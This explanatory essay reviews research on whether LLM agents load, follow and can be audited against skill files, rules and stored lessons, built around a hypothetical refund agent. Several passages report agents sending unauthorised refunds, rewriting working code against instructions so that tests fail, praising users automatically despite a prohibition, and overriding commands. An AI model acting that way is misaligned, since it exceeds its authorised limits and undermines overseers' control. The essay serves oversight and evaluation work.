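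In a separate test on 100 new tasks, with three runs each, success rose from 41.0% to 49.3% when Quan and Liu supplied the matching skill by hand. Most of that benefit disappeared when a search had to find the skill. The form of the entry also mattered. When the model received the raw trajectory of a matching task instead, with the answer removed, success fell to 7.0%.

The results for the optional skill are more worrying for oversight, because permission to ignore a bad entry was not enough to protect the agent from it. When no matching skill existed, the system supplied the nearest one and told the agent that it might be outdated and to ignore it if it did not fit. Success fell from 16.7% to 11.4%, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. In some trajectories, a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong web page after it had stopped making progress.

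Loading every entry would make auditing easier, because M(x) would always equal M. The result for all fifty skills shows how large the drawbacks can be, at least for a small model with long procedures. Three one-sentence rules add little text, so the retailer can reasonably put R1 in a file that loads in every run and retrieve only the longer procedures.

### How much better selection recovers

These losses are partly due to crude selection methods, which several researchers have tried to improve. One approach is to group the skills so that the model first picks a category and then a skill within it, choosing from only a few options each time. Xiaoxiao Li found that this reduced the losses in large libraries.

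Tan and colleagues went further and searched for parts of skills. Their system, SkillZip, splits each skill into sections by role, such as inputs, operations, preconditions and checks. A skill for cleaning spreadsheets and one for building pivot tables may have similar overall descriptions because they share steps for tidying column headers, but their later steps and checks differ. Matching sections lets the search use those differences.

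In the test with 100,000 skills, SkillZip chose a similar but wrong skill for 12.4% of queries, and SkillDAG did so for 48.2%. SkillZip ranked the right skill first for 65.1% of queries, compared with 41.8% for SkillDAG. Better selection also improved task results with the model MiniMax-M2.7. The average score on the SkillsBench benchmark was 33.3% with SkillZip and 27.3% with SkillDAG, and the success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks was 79.3% with SkillZip and 67.1% with SkillDAG. This is good evidence that much of the loss is avoidable, although SkillZip still ranked a wrong skill first for about a third of queries in the 100,000-skill test.

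SkillZip makes an auditor's work harder in one respect, because the model may not work from the text a person reads in the library. To save space, SkillZip replaces routines that recur across skills with compressed units, and it may give the model only a unit's name, an outline or a summary of its inputs, conditions and checks. Tan and colleagues compared the details their system extracted with human annotations. Preconditions and guards, the conditions under which a step may go ahead, were the hardest to extract, with an exact match in 79.6% of cases, because they are often implicit. If the system missed R1, which is a guard, the staff would still see it in the library, but the model would receive a refund procedure without a limit.

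The evidence that maintaining a library helps is weaker. SkillOps merges duplicate skills, repairs or retires failing ones and adds missing checks before any agent searches the library. Song and colleagues applied it to a library of 200 skills and gave the maintained library to seven other agents, whose success rates on ALFWorld rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points.

The paper's own agent stayed near 80% as the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills and the share of defective ones rose from 15% to 90%, while the best rival stayed near 50%. But the rivals in this test lacked the correct task details, such as which object to move. With those details, the same rival had scored 70.6% at 200 skills, which reduces the lead from about 29 points to 9.

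The SkillOps agent also held steady without maintenance, scoring 71.9% with 200 skills and 72.4% with 1,000. Maintenance added about 8 points at either size, so it doesn't explain the stability, which seems to come from how the agent selects and combines skills. The larger libraries were also partly artificial, since Song and colleagues had only 229 real skills and added deliberately damaged variants to reach the larger sizes.

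### What a load log should contain

To learn why the agent refunded one particular coat, an auditor needs a load log, because average rates don't explain individual decisions. The log records which entries were in the model's input during the run and when they entered it.

Zhang defines the events that such a log must record separately: a search that returns nothing, a search that returns candidates, the surfacing of an entry (its appearance among the candidates the agent can see), and the loading of an entry. The software that assembles the input can record all of these without relying on the model's own report, which makes the log more trustworthy than the marks ACE's generator uses to label bullets as helpful. Determining whether the agent then followed the entry requires a judgement or an experiment.

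Parts of such a log already exist. SkillZip records the sections it selected for each query, the level of detail it gave the model, any text it expanded later, and where each section came from. For the coat, a simple log might look like this:

| Step | Event | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System lists names and descriptions | R1, R2, R3 |
| 2 | Search returns candidates | R3, R2 |
| 3 | Agent loads full text | R3, version 4 |
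| 5 | Agent sends refund of $340 | |
| 7 | Agent loads full text | R1, version 2 |

A log that listed the entries loaded during the run without their order would name both R1 and R3, and the auditor might conclude that the agent had read the limit and ignored it, when it had opened R1 two steps after the money had gone. The version numbers also matter because someone may have edited R3 since the run. If the system shortens entries or removes them from the input partway through a run, the log should include the text the model received.

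From this record, the auditor can rule out any influence of R1's full text on the refund, though its description was in the input from the first step. Rewording the full text would therefore not have helped. The retailer could instead load R1 in every run and use the logs to check what share of refunds above $200 were issued with the rule already in the input.

The log is much less informative about R3. It shows that R3's text was present before the refund, but the agent might have issued the refund without it. Comparing runs that loaded R3 with runs that didn't would not establish whether R3 affects refunds, because the agent tends to load R3 when a customer mentions her bank, and those customers may differ from the rest.

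## Whether the words of a rule change what the agent does

To find out whether R3 caused the refund of the $340 coat, the retailer needs a perturbation test, which compares the agent's behavior on the same tasks with the entry intact and with it altered or removed. Researchers have run many such tests, and their results seem to conflict. Some agents did about as well when their lessons were replaced with gibberish, while others reversed nearly all their choices because of a single sentence.

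### Lessons replaced with gibberish

Zhao and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether agents rely on the experience in their libraries. They tested 13 models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on nine benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics, household tasks and web tasks. The agents ran in four published frameworks. Three of these, ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory, give agents both raw trajectories and condensed lessons, while ReasoningBank stores only lessons. ExpeL gathers experience in advance, Dynamic Cheatsheet gathers it while the agent works, and G-Memory is for teams of agents.

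The researchers altered the stored experience before the model received it:

| Change | Raw trajectories | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Delete the steps, keep the heading | Delete the lessons, keep the heading |
| Irrelevant | Use trajectories from unrelated tasks | Use general remarks, such as "Literature contains various genres and styles" |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | – |
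| Corrupt | – | Put error markers in place of key words |
| Filler | – | Replace everything with strings of symbols |

In further runs they left out one kind of experience altogether, including its heading.

Agents depended heavily on the trajectories. A G-Memory team running on Qwen3-235B solved 78.4% of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. With irrelevant trajectories in place of its reference examples, it solved 47.8%. With symbols in place of its lessons, it solved 77.6%, one task fewer. A team running on GPT-5.2 fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the steps of its own past trajectories were shuffled, while changes to its lessons had little or no consistent effect. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones but were no more sensitive to changes in their lessons.

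The lessons might have mattered so little because the trajectories already contained the same information. ReasoningBank can be used to check this because it gives the agent only lessons. On four groups of tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse without the lessons. But they did about as well with corrupted, irrelevant or gibberish lessons as with the original ones, and sometimes slightly better. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models were similarly insensitive to these changes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lessons help even though the agent doesn't rely on their meaning, perhaps because a block of text in that position has some effect regardless of its content. If that is right, a person who studies the lessons learns little about why the agent succeeds.

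This test could have missed small effects. Each WebArena group had between 106 and 187 tasks, and Zhao and colleagues report no repeat runs or confidence intervals, so chance could have produced a difference of several points or hidden a real effect. The corrupted lessons were also less damaged than the name suggests. In the published example, an agent could still have read and followed most of the advice.

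Zhao and colleagues also tested ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Each set had 100 questions, so one point is one question:

| Experience in the input | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 | 48 |
| Trajectories empty | 65 | 43 |
| Trajectories shuffled | 63 | 46 |
| Trajectories irrelevant | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons empty | 63 | 47 |
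| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 45 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 |

Every change raised the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA and lowered it on Musique, by at most five questions. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, six of the seven changes raised the Musique score. These differences look like noise around a single unchanged run, and changing the trajectories affected the score no more than changing the lessons did. The table is therefore evidence that these questions don't need stored experience, not that agents ignore lessons in particular.

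### Why the lessons had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The first, which the table illustrates, is that training already gives the model enough information to answer knowledge-heavy questions. They also suggest that the lessons are often too vague or don't fit the task, and that models give more weight to the current run than to stored advice.

The researchers examined the quality of the lessons by collecting WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. For the two Qwen3 models, 61–87% of these failures came from distraction, in which the agent pursued a different goal because of the lesson. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures also often came from outdated assumptions about a web page or from jumping to conclusions. In one task, a customer wanted to know the refund due on a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent's memory included advice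 not to open an order's details when the total was already visible. The agent cited this advice, skipped the details and reported $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the order and gave the correct answer, $365.42.

This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents ignore their lessons, because a lesson that misleads an agent has changed its behaviour. If lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, the average score can stay the same even though the agent follows many of them closely. Gibberish would then score about as well as real lessons, because replacing the lessons with gibberish removes both the help and the harm.

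To examine the explanation based on the model's internal processing, Zhao and colleagues used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Lessons scored low in every layer. Trajectories had a moderate and steady score, and the record of the current run dominated the later layers. But they measured this just before the agent's final action. A lesson that had determined which page the agent opened ten steps earlier would score low at that point, because its influence would already be part of the record of the current run.

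### What a success score misses

The study defines faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but it compares altered and unaltered runs only by success rate or exact match. It shows actions only in a few sample runs, such as the one about the cancelled order. This is a serious gap for oversight, because text can change how an agent works without changing whether it succeeds. R1 exists only because the retailer cares whether the agent asks a supervisor first, but the owner of the coat gets her $340 either way, so a score for resolved complaints would be the same.

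Scoring actions can reveal an effect of lessons, as it did in Nakayashiki's experiment on luck. Another example is *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which compares rules written by people with rules that a program had optimised. On short programming problems, the optimised rules cut the average solution from 21.7 lines to 12.7 with a comparable pass rate of 99%, so the pass rate alone would not have shown an effect.

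*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often coding agents succeeded and how they behaved. The study ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file, and on 300 tasks from better-known projects that had none. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by models lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and raised costs by more than 20%.

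Yet the agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap may be because projects that mention uv are set up for it. But on the same tasks, the agents also used such tools more often when the file was present than when it was absent, and they ran more tests and read more files. That extra work explains the higher cost. Many files also contain an overview of the project's structure, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

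A smaller study by Khatri (2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests why following a file may not lead to success. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its runs without an AGENTS.md file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Khatri examined runs that nearly succeeded and found that the agents usually lacked skill rather than information. In one, the agent built the whole feature but introduced a bug that no list of project conventions would have prevented.

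One of Khatri's projects had a file warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. On that project, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text as needed. Khatri found this pattern after the fact and in only a handful of tasks, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it fits with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents tested more when files typically encouraged testing. Both results are what one would expect if the agents were acting on the files' content.

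### Rules drawn at random

Another finding based on success scores seems to make the content of rules irrelevant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, gave a coding agent either rules curated by experts or rules drawn at random. Each set raised its success rate by 13.8 points on part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

If any rules will do, the wording of a particular rule is unlikely to be what improves the results, but the agent may still be responding to what the rules mean. Rules drawn at random from other projects will include several that are good advice almost anywhere, such as an instruction to run the tests before finishing. The same study found that the only rules that helped on their own were prohibitions, which would be strange if the agent responded only to the presence of a rule file and not to its meaning.

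Given this finding, a retailer that adds 30 carefully chosen rules to the agent it oversees and sees better results can't conclude that its choice of rules made the difference. To find out, it would have to compare them with 30 rules of a similar kind that it had not chosen carefully.

### Rules that reversed the agent's choices

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with success scores by recording which of two implementations coding agents chose when both would pass the tests. They asked the agents to extend a small web application. In one case, the new code could return a task's ID as a number or as text. When all the existing code used numbers, the agents did too.

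The researchers then asked for text instead, in one of three ways. They stated a rule and said that it took precedence over the existing code, or they showed a snippet of code that returned text, or they did both. They repeated this with a second choice, about the format of the whole response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol each made both choices 15 times under each condition:

| Guidance | Runs with working code and the requested choice |
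|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| Code example | 38 of 60 |
| Written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Rule and example | 60 of 60 |

Of the 240 runs, 238 passed the tests, so test results alone would have shown no effect from the rule. The effect also held outside this purpose-built application. In four real open-source projects, a rule in the agent's instruction file raised the number of runs in which the agent made the requested choice from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

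Zhu and colleagues didn't test a scrambled version of the rule, but they hardly needed to. Scrambled text might make an agent slightly more or less careful, but it could not plausibly lead 59 of 60 runs to one specific choice that the agents never made without guidance.

Existing code had a very strong influence on the agents in this study. Across six such choices and four agents, 359 of 360 runs departed from the agent's usual preference when all the existing code did. But a written rule worked better than a snippet at getting agents to go against that code, which complicates the idea that agents learn from concrete examples and neglect abstract statements. The snippet alone never made Claude Sonnet 4.6 switch to text IDs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the snippet is just one more precedent among many, whereas the rule states which precedent to follow.

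Agents can follow a written rule even when it is wrong. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, a file might ask the agent to print messages when the code had moved to a logging system. The study covered 16 kinds of convention and reversed the roles of file and code in about half the projects for each kind, so a model's own preference for one convention could not produce the result.

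Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. The main exceptions were conventions about money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

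Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the inconsistency. With the rest of the input unchanged, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working code.

Their explanation is that the instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while code reaches it as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text on a web page can't take control of an agent. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the added sentence was also the only one that dealt directly with this kind of conflict.

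### Why the results differ

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears on both sides of the split, so differences between models cannot fully explain it. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, it scored 53% with its lessons intact and 47–56% with them altered. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, it followed the written rule in all 30 runs.

Specificity probably explains some of the difference. One of the ExpeL lessons is to refine a search with more context when it keeps returning unrelated results. Many searches would satisfy that advice, so it is hard to tell whether the agent followed it, whereas the rule about text IDs permits only one outcome. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) offers some support. Coding agents solved the most tasks when the researchers gave them a compact summary of the right earlier task instead of the fuller record. The gains were often small when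 agents had to find earlier experience themselves.

But being specific isn't enough. The code snippet in Zhu and colleagues' study was as specific as the rule and still failed in 22 of 60 runs.

Another factor is whether the text asks for something the agent would do anyway. Capable models already refine failed searches, so deleting advice to do so changes little. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes a tool that writes skills and rules for a coding project and keeps those that pass a test. One set of its rules covered conventions that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke, and it raised that model's pass rate by 66.7 points. The same set added only 5.6 points with Claude Sonnet 5, which already followed most of the conventions, and a gain that small could be chance. The rules were equally specific in both cases, but Sonnet 5 had fewer mistakes to correct.

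By first running the agent without the rules, the retailer can find out whether each rule is aligned with the agent's unprompted behaviour, opposed to it or neutral. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels its rules in this way.

The way a system presents the text may also matter. ExpeL tells the agent to "Use these as references to help you perform this task", while Claude Code tells the model that it must follow the instructions in CLAUDE.md exactly. Codex doesn't use such emphasis, yet it followed the outdated files even more often than Claude Code did, so the emphasis isn't essential. But both Codex and Claude Code present the file as instructions, whereas an agent can disregard a reference without disobeying.

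No study has recorded an agent's actions while varying a rule's specificity, its conflict with the agent's default behavior and its presentation one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. There is good evidence that a specific instruction can change conduct when it contradicts what the agent would otherwise do. The evidence for general lessons shows a weak effect on success, and their effect on conduct is largely unknown. R1 looks more like the coding rules because it names a fixed amount and a forbidden action. R2 is closer to the lessons, because an agent can give in to an upset customer by many small steps. But an agent gives up nothing by following a coding convention, whereas following R1 makes it harder to satisfy the customer, so the retailer can't assume that its agent will respond to R1 as strongly.

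### Testing R1

To test R1, the retailer should use claims where the rule makes a difference, which means claims above $200. It should measure whether the agent sends the money without approval, not whether the customer is satisfied. It can then run the same claims with several versions of the entry:

| Entry in the agent's input | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|
| R1 as written | The starting point |
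| No entry | Whether having R1 makes a difference at all |
| Meaningless text of the same length | Whether extra text alone has an effect |
| An unrelated rule, such as one about greetings | Whether any sensible rule has the same effect |
| R1 with a limit of $500 | Whether the agent applies the stated amount |

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a comparison in which the same agent fixed the same bug with an outdated instruction, a corrected one, and no instruction.

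The version with a $500 limit is particularly informative for claims such as the $340 coat. If the agent asks a supervisor under the original rule but pays at once under the altered one, it must be responding to the number. Removing the rule can be less informative, because another part of the input may have the same effect. If the system prompt also contains the $200 limit, deleting only R1 or only that line would change nothing, though the agent might well exceed the limit if both were deleted.

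### When the agent selects the cases

If the agent decides whether to open R1, the retailer might want to know how much R1 helps in the runs where the agent opens it, but this is easy to measure incorrectly.

Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, examined the problem with 17 models on programming and mathematics tasks. Each model attempted every task twice, once with a tool for searching a skill library and once without. They then took the tasks on which the model had retrieved a skill and counted two kinds of change. A helpful flip is a task that the model failed without the library and solved with it, and a harmful flip is the reverse. With b helpful flips and c harmful flips among n such tasks, the estimated effect is

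(b − c) / n

On a set of short programming problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 9.1 points less accurate on the tasks where it retrieved a skill than it was on those same tasks without the library. It was still 31.6 points more accurate on those tasks than on the rest, but this doesn't show that the skills helped, because the model tended to look for skills on tasks that it found easier anyway.

Cho and Park also varied the text that the search returned. Over three samples of problems, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell by 15.9 points when it retrieved real skills, 15.1 with irrelevant skills, 10.2 with uninformative text and 9.1 with deliberately misleading skills. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also did worse with every kind of text. The damage therefore can't come only from badly written skills. But like Zhao and colleagues, Cho and Park compared only whether the answers were correct, and their tasks were short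 ones that the models could often solve unaided.

Comparing each task with itself removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but Zhang shows that it doesn't remove luck within a task. His example uses a module that has no effect whatsoever. Every run succeeds or fails on the toss of a fair coin, and the agent happens to call the module exactly when the coin comes up heads, which is also when the run succeeds. The evaluator keeps only the runs that called the module and pairs each with a separate run that had no module. All the runs in the first group succeed, as do half of those in the second:

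1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The useless module seems to raise the success rate by 50 points. If both runs in each pair depended on the same toss, the difference would correctly be zero. Cho and Park start both runs from the same random seed, which might have a similar effect, but the runs can diverge immediately because their prompts differ. Cho and Park say that their measure is not an unbiased estimate of a causal effect.

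The refund agent could produce the same illusion. Suppose it opens R1 only in runs where it is already wary of the customer. It would rarely pay without approval in those runs whatever the wording of R1, but R1 would appear to be the reason.

The retailer can avoid this by randomly choosing which runs have R1 available and comparing all the runs in the two groups, including those where the agent never opened R1. That comparison measures the effect of making R1 available. To isolate the effect of reading R1's full text, the retailer could save the state of a run just before the agent opens the entry, then continue one copy with the text and another without it.

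### How many runs are enough

The same agent can treat the same claim differently from one run to the next. Giampieri tested the same set of rules twice on the same tasks, and the two pass rates differed by 3.3 points. A retailer that had edited a rule between the two tests might have mistaken that difference for the effect of the edit.

Looking at individual tasks makes such mistakes more likely. Zhang considers a rule that has no effect, tested on tasks the agent solves half the time. If an evaluator runs each task three times with the rule and three times without it, the agent will do worse with the rule on about 34% of tasks by chance alone. A list of "cases where the rule did harm" would include all of these tasks. Adding more tasks wouldn't reduce that percentage, but running each task more times would make each comparison more reliable.

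For detecting an average effect, by contrast, adding tasks helps most. Khatri estimates that an experiment with three runs per task would need about 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in success rate. Khatri's own study had 17 tasks, so it would probably have missed such a difference.

### A rule that is accurate but may do nothing

Suppose the retailer runs 100 claims above $200 with R1 in the input and 100 without it. The agent sends two unauthorised refunds with the rule and three without it. R1 seems to have prevented one refund in 100, and the usual formula gives the 95% interval for that difference:

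(0.03 − 0.02) ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100) = 0.01 ± 0.043

The result is about −3 to +5 points. A method that suits rare events better, which Zhu and colleagues use for their own comparisons, gives about −4 to +7. R1 may prevent several unauthorised refunds in every 100 claims, have no effect, or cause a few. Two hundred runs are too few to tell which, so the experiment hasn't shown that R1 has no effect. If the true rates were 2% and 3%, the retailer would need roughly 3,800 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

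R1 nevertheless describes the agent's behaviour well. A manager who used it to predict that the agent would ask for approval would have been right in 98 of 100 runs with the rule and 97 of 100 without it. If the agent's caution comes from its training, that prediction could fail after the retailer changes the model, even with R1 still in place.

Rules that correct a common fault are much easier to test. In the earlier example, R2 cut the agent's concessions from 40 in 100 to 15. The same calculation gives an effect of 13 to 37 percentage points, so 100 runs in each group are plenty to show that the rule changes what the agent does.

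The retailer can also make R1 easier to test. It could choose harder claims, where the customer is insistent and no supervisor is answering, so that the agent without R1 breaks the limit more often. It could also use the version of R1 with a $500 limit. If the agent then pays for the $340 coat without approval in 80 of 100 runs, instead of two, it is reading the rule and acting on the amount. Removing R1 made almost no difference in the first experiment because the agent would have asked a supervisor anyway. The agent could still follow R1 closely when the rule differs from what it would otherwise do.

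## How reliably rules are obeyed, and what enforcement adds

In the invented test of R1, the refund agent asked for approval on 98 of 100 claims above $200 when it had the rule in its input. A retailer deciding whether to let the agent send money needs to know that rate, even if R1 didn't cause it. The retailer also needs to know whether similar rates hold for other rules, longer libraries and longer conversations.

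### Countable rules and rules about manner

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) audited a working agent against its own system prompt. The agent ran on GPT-4o and guided young adults through four sessions of reflection on their careers. It was one arm of a randomized trial, and the other participants answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. The trial team ran the study twice, with a different prompt each time. Two people coded a sample of turns by hand. Language models were tested against those codes and then labelled all 17,930 turns.

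Nepal and colleagues separate countable rules, which anyone can check from the output, from dispositional rules, which describe a manner. Under the second prompt the agent did the following:

| Rule | Kind | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Countable | Kept to the limit in 72% of replies |
| End each session with the scripted steps | Countable | Did so in 98% of sessions |
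| Do not be overly agreeable or validate automatically | Dispositional | Praised, approved or reassured in 51.7% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging follow-up questions | Dispositional | Challenged the participant in 1.2% of turns |

The last two figures do not measure compliance. The prompt set no limit on praise, and about 40% of the praise in the hand-coded sample was brief openers such as "Great". Nobody wanted a challenge in every turn, so the 1.2% figure does not mean that the agent broke the rule in the other 98.8%.

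Other results are stronger evidence that the agent ignored these rules. More than half of the participants were never challenged in any session. Under the first prompt, which didn't mention challenging participants, the agent challenged them in 1.1% of turns. Praise also looked automatic, which the prompt forbade. The agent praised participants in 48–57% of turns, whether they had explored an option, described a hard day or typed a few words.

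The evidence is limited because it comes from one old model, the participants changed along with the prompt, and the two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge. Still, challenges were so rare that they would be rare under any reasonable definition.

The agent also broke rules that could be checked by counting. The first prompt told it to ask one question at a time, but 39% of its turns asked for two or more answers. The prompt also required at least 15 participant responses per session, but only 7% of sessions reached that number. Under the second prompt, the share of replies within the two-sentence limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

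A countable rule has the advantage that someone can see when it fails. A short script could have found the long replies on the first day, but Nepal and colleagues needed a codebook, human coders and a year-old archive of conversations to find the missing challenges. The retailer could therefore measure exactly how often R1, a countable rule, is obeyed, but could only form an impression of how often R2, a dispositional rule, is.

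A high compliance rate also doesn't show that a rule is good. The career agent was instructed to get participants to settle on a goal or a plan, and it pressed them persistently. Those it pressed the most reported more doubt about their careers at the end. The agent also pressed indecisive people more, so the pressure may not have caused the doubt, but no one would have known to check for a problem from the compliance figures alone.

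### Default behaviour, placement and wording

*Harness-IF*, the coding benchmark that labels rules by whether they oppose an agent's unprompted behaviour, tested 12 models on 60 tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The models followed 72.1–85.9% of the rules that applied, but only 66.1–78.6% of those that opposed their defaults. Every model did worse on those rules than overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. An overall compliance rate therefore overstates how reliably an agent follows rules that oppose its defaults, because it includes rules the agent would have followed anyway.

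These percentages are approximate. A language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and in an earlier audit its verdicts matched human ones only 69% of the time. Where a program alone decided, the average gap was larger, at 13.1 points, though the mix of rules was also different.

A smaller experiment in the same work tested whether a rule's location affects whether an agent follows it. The researchers put two contradictory rules in different places, swapped them, and recorded which one the agent followed. Over 916 runs with nine older models, rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's message tied for first, ahead of rules in tool descriptions, with rules in skill descriptions last. Only six of the nine models showed exactly this order, and the experiment used only four pairs of rules. Still, the retailer has a reason not to keep R1 only in a skill if the system prompt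 also tells the agent to resolve complaints quickly.

Wording seems to matter too. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) compared ways of storing users' corrections so that an agent applies them in later sessions. In each of 71 scenarios, the agent received a correction while working on one company and was then tested on another. It scored 10% on compliance with no memory, 55% when the system retrieved pieces of the old conversations, and 95% when the system had rewritten the corrections as short commands and supplied each one at the step where it applied.

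An intermediate version gave the agent both the commands and the users' original corrections. The agent followed the commands reliably and often ignored the corrections. But the commands were always in the input, labeled mandatory, while the system had to retrieve the corrections. The final version changed retrieval, timing and the handling of conflicts as well as wording. Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that the design can't separate these effects, so it is unclear how many of the 40 points came from the imperative form.

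In one of their variants, which added a one-sentence reason to each command, compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model. They report that the model sometimes weighed the reason and overrode the command. This is awkward for human oversight, because a reviewer can judge a rule much better with the reason next to it. The retailer could keep the reasons where only people see them, for example in the comments that Claude Code removes before the model receives the file.

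If phrasing lessons as commands does raise compliance, it will do so for bad advice too. R3 combines a doubtful generalisation about chargebacks with a plain order to refund at once. A system that turns every lesson into a command would make agents follow R3 more closely, however weak the evidence for it.

### From ten rules to 160

An agent that reliably follows each individual rule can still break at least one in nearly every response if it has enough rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules at once. Every list included the same five rules, among them an exact closing sentence, a word-count range and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked each rule, and each model wrote 160 essays at each list length.

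The share of essays that kept every rule was:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

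With 80 rules, four of 800 essays followed every rule. Eliav wrote the rules as bullet points, plain lines, prose and tables, and no format prevented the collapse in full compliance. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message improved compliance with individual rules for two models, reduced it for two, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

None of these models is its developer's largest, and stronger ones may stay reliable with more rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier test, IFScale, in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while others got worse from the start. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. How performance declines therefore depends on the model,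 so the retailer can't treat 80 as a general limit.

### Why small failure rates add up

Part of this collapse is simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent keeps each of 80 rules in 98% of responses, and a failure on one rule says nothing about failures on the others. It then keeps all 80 together in

0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20

or about 20% of responses. For all 80 to hold in 90% of responses, it would have to keep each one 99.87% of the time.

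If each of 80 rules is broken in 2% of responses, the share of responses that follow every rule can be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how the failures overlap. The average response contains 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 breaches in every case. If all the rules fail in the same 2% of responses, perhaps because the rule file failed to load, the agent follows every rule in the other 98%. If the breaches are spread as evenly as possible, every response contains one or two, so none is fully compliant.

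Some measurements do come close to what we would expect if a model followed each rule independently of the others. Kutomanov cites work by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o kept each of ten rules 85% of the time. If the rules were independent, all ten would hold in 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, of responses, and the measured share was 21%.

In Eliav's experiment the arithmetic explains only part of the drop. Claude Sonnet 5 kept all of ten rules in 93.8% of essays. If every rule had stayed as reliable in longer lists, and the failures were independent, doubling the list would simply square that figure:

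| Rules | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 75.0% |
| 40 | 77% | 23.8% |
| 80 | 60% | 0% |

The prediction is if anything too low, because the harder, structural rules stay at five as the list grows. Longer lists must therefore have made individual rules less likely to be followed, or spread the failures across more essays, or both. One likely reason is that an essay of fixed length has limited room for required words, so the rules compete for space.

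A refund library is less demanding than these essays in one respect, because most of its rules apply only to some customers. If five of 80 rules apply to the torn coat, and the agent follows each of them 98% of the time, with independent failures, it will follow all five about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). This assumes that including the other 75 rules in the input causes no errors.

### Instruction capacity

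Kutomanov designed an experiment to measure the harm that extra rules do by themselves. Each rule requires the model to replace one word with another while copying a text of random words. The replacements don't interfere with each other, and a program can check the word at every position. The number of rules can vary independently of the text's length and the share of words that need replacing.

The instruction capacity of a model is the number of rules, m, that solves

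π(m; x₀) = q

Here π is the probability of a correct replacement, q is the standard the user sets, and x₀ means that every other kind of load is at its lowest. Kutomanov estimated from 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini that the model's capacity was 37–38 rules at a standard of 95%, and about half that when every word in the text needed replacing.

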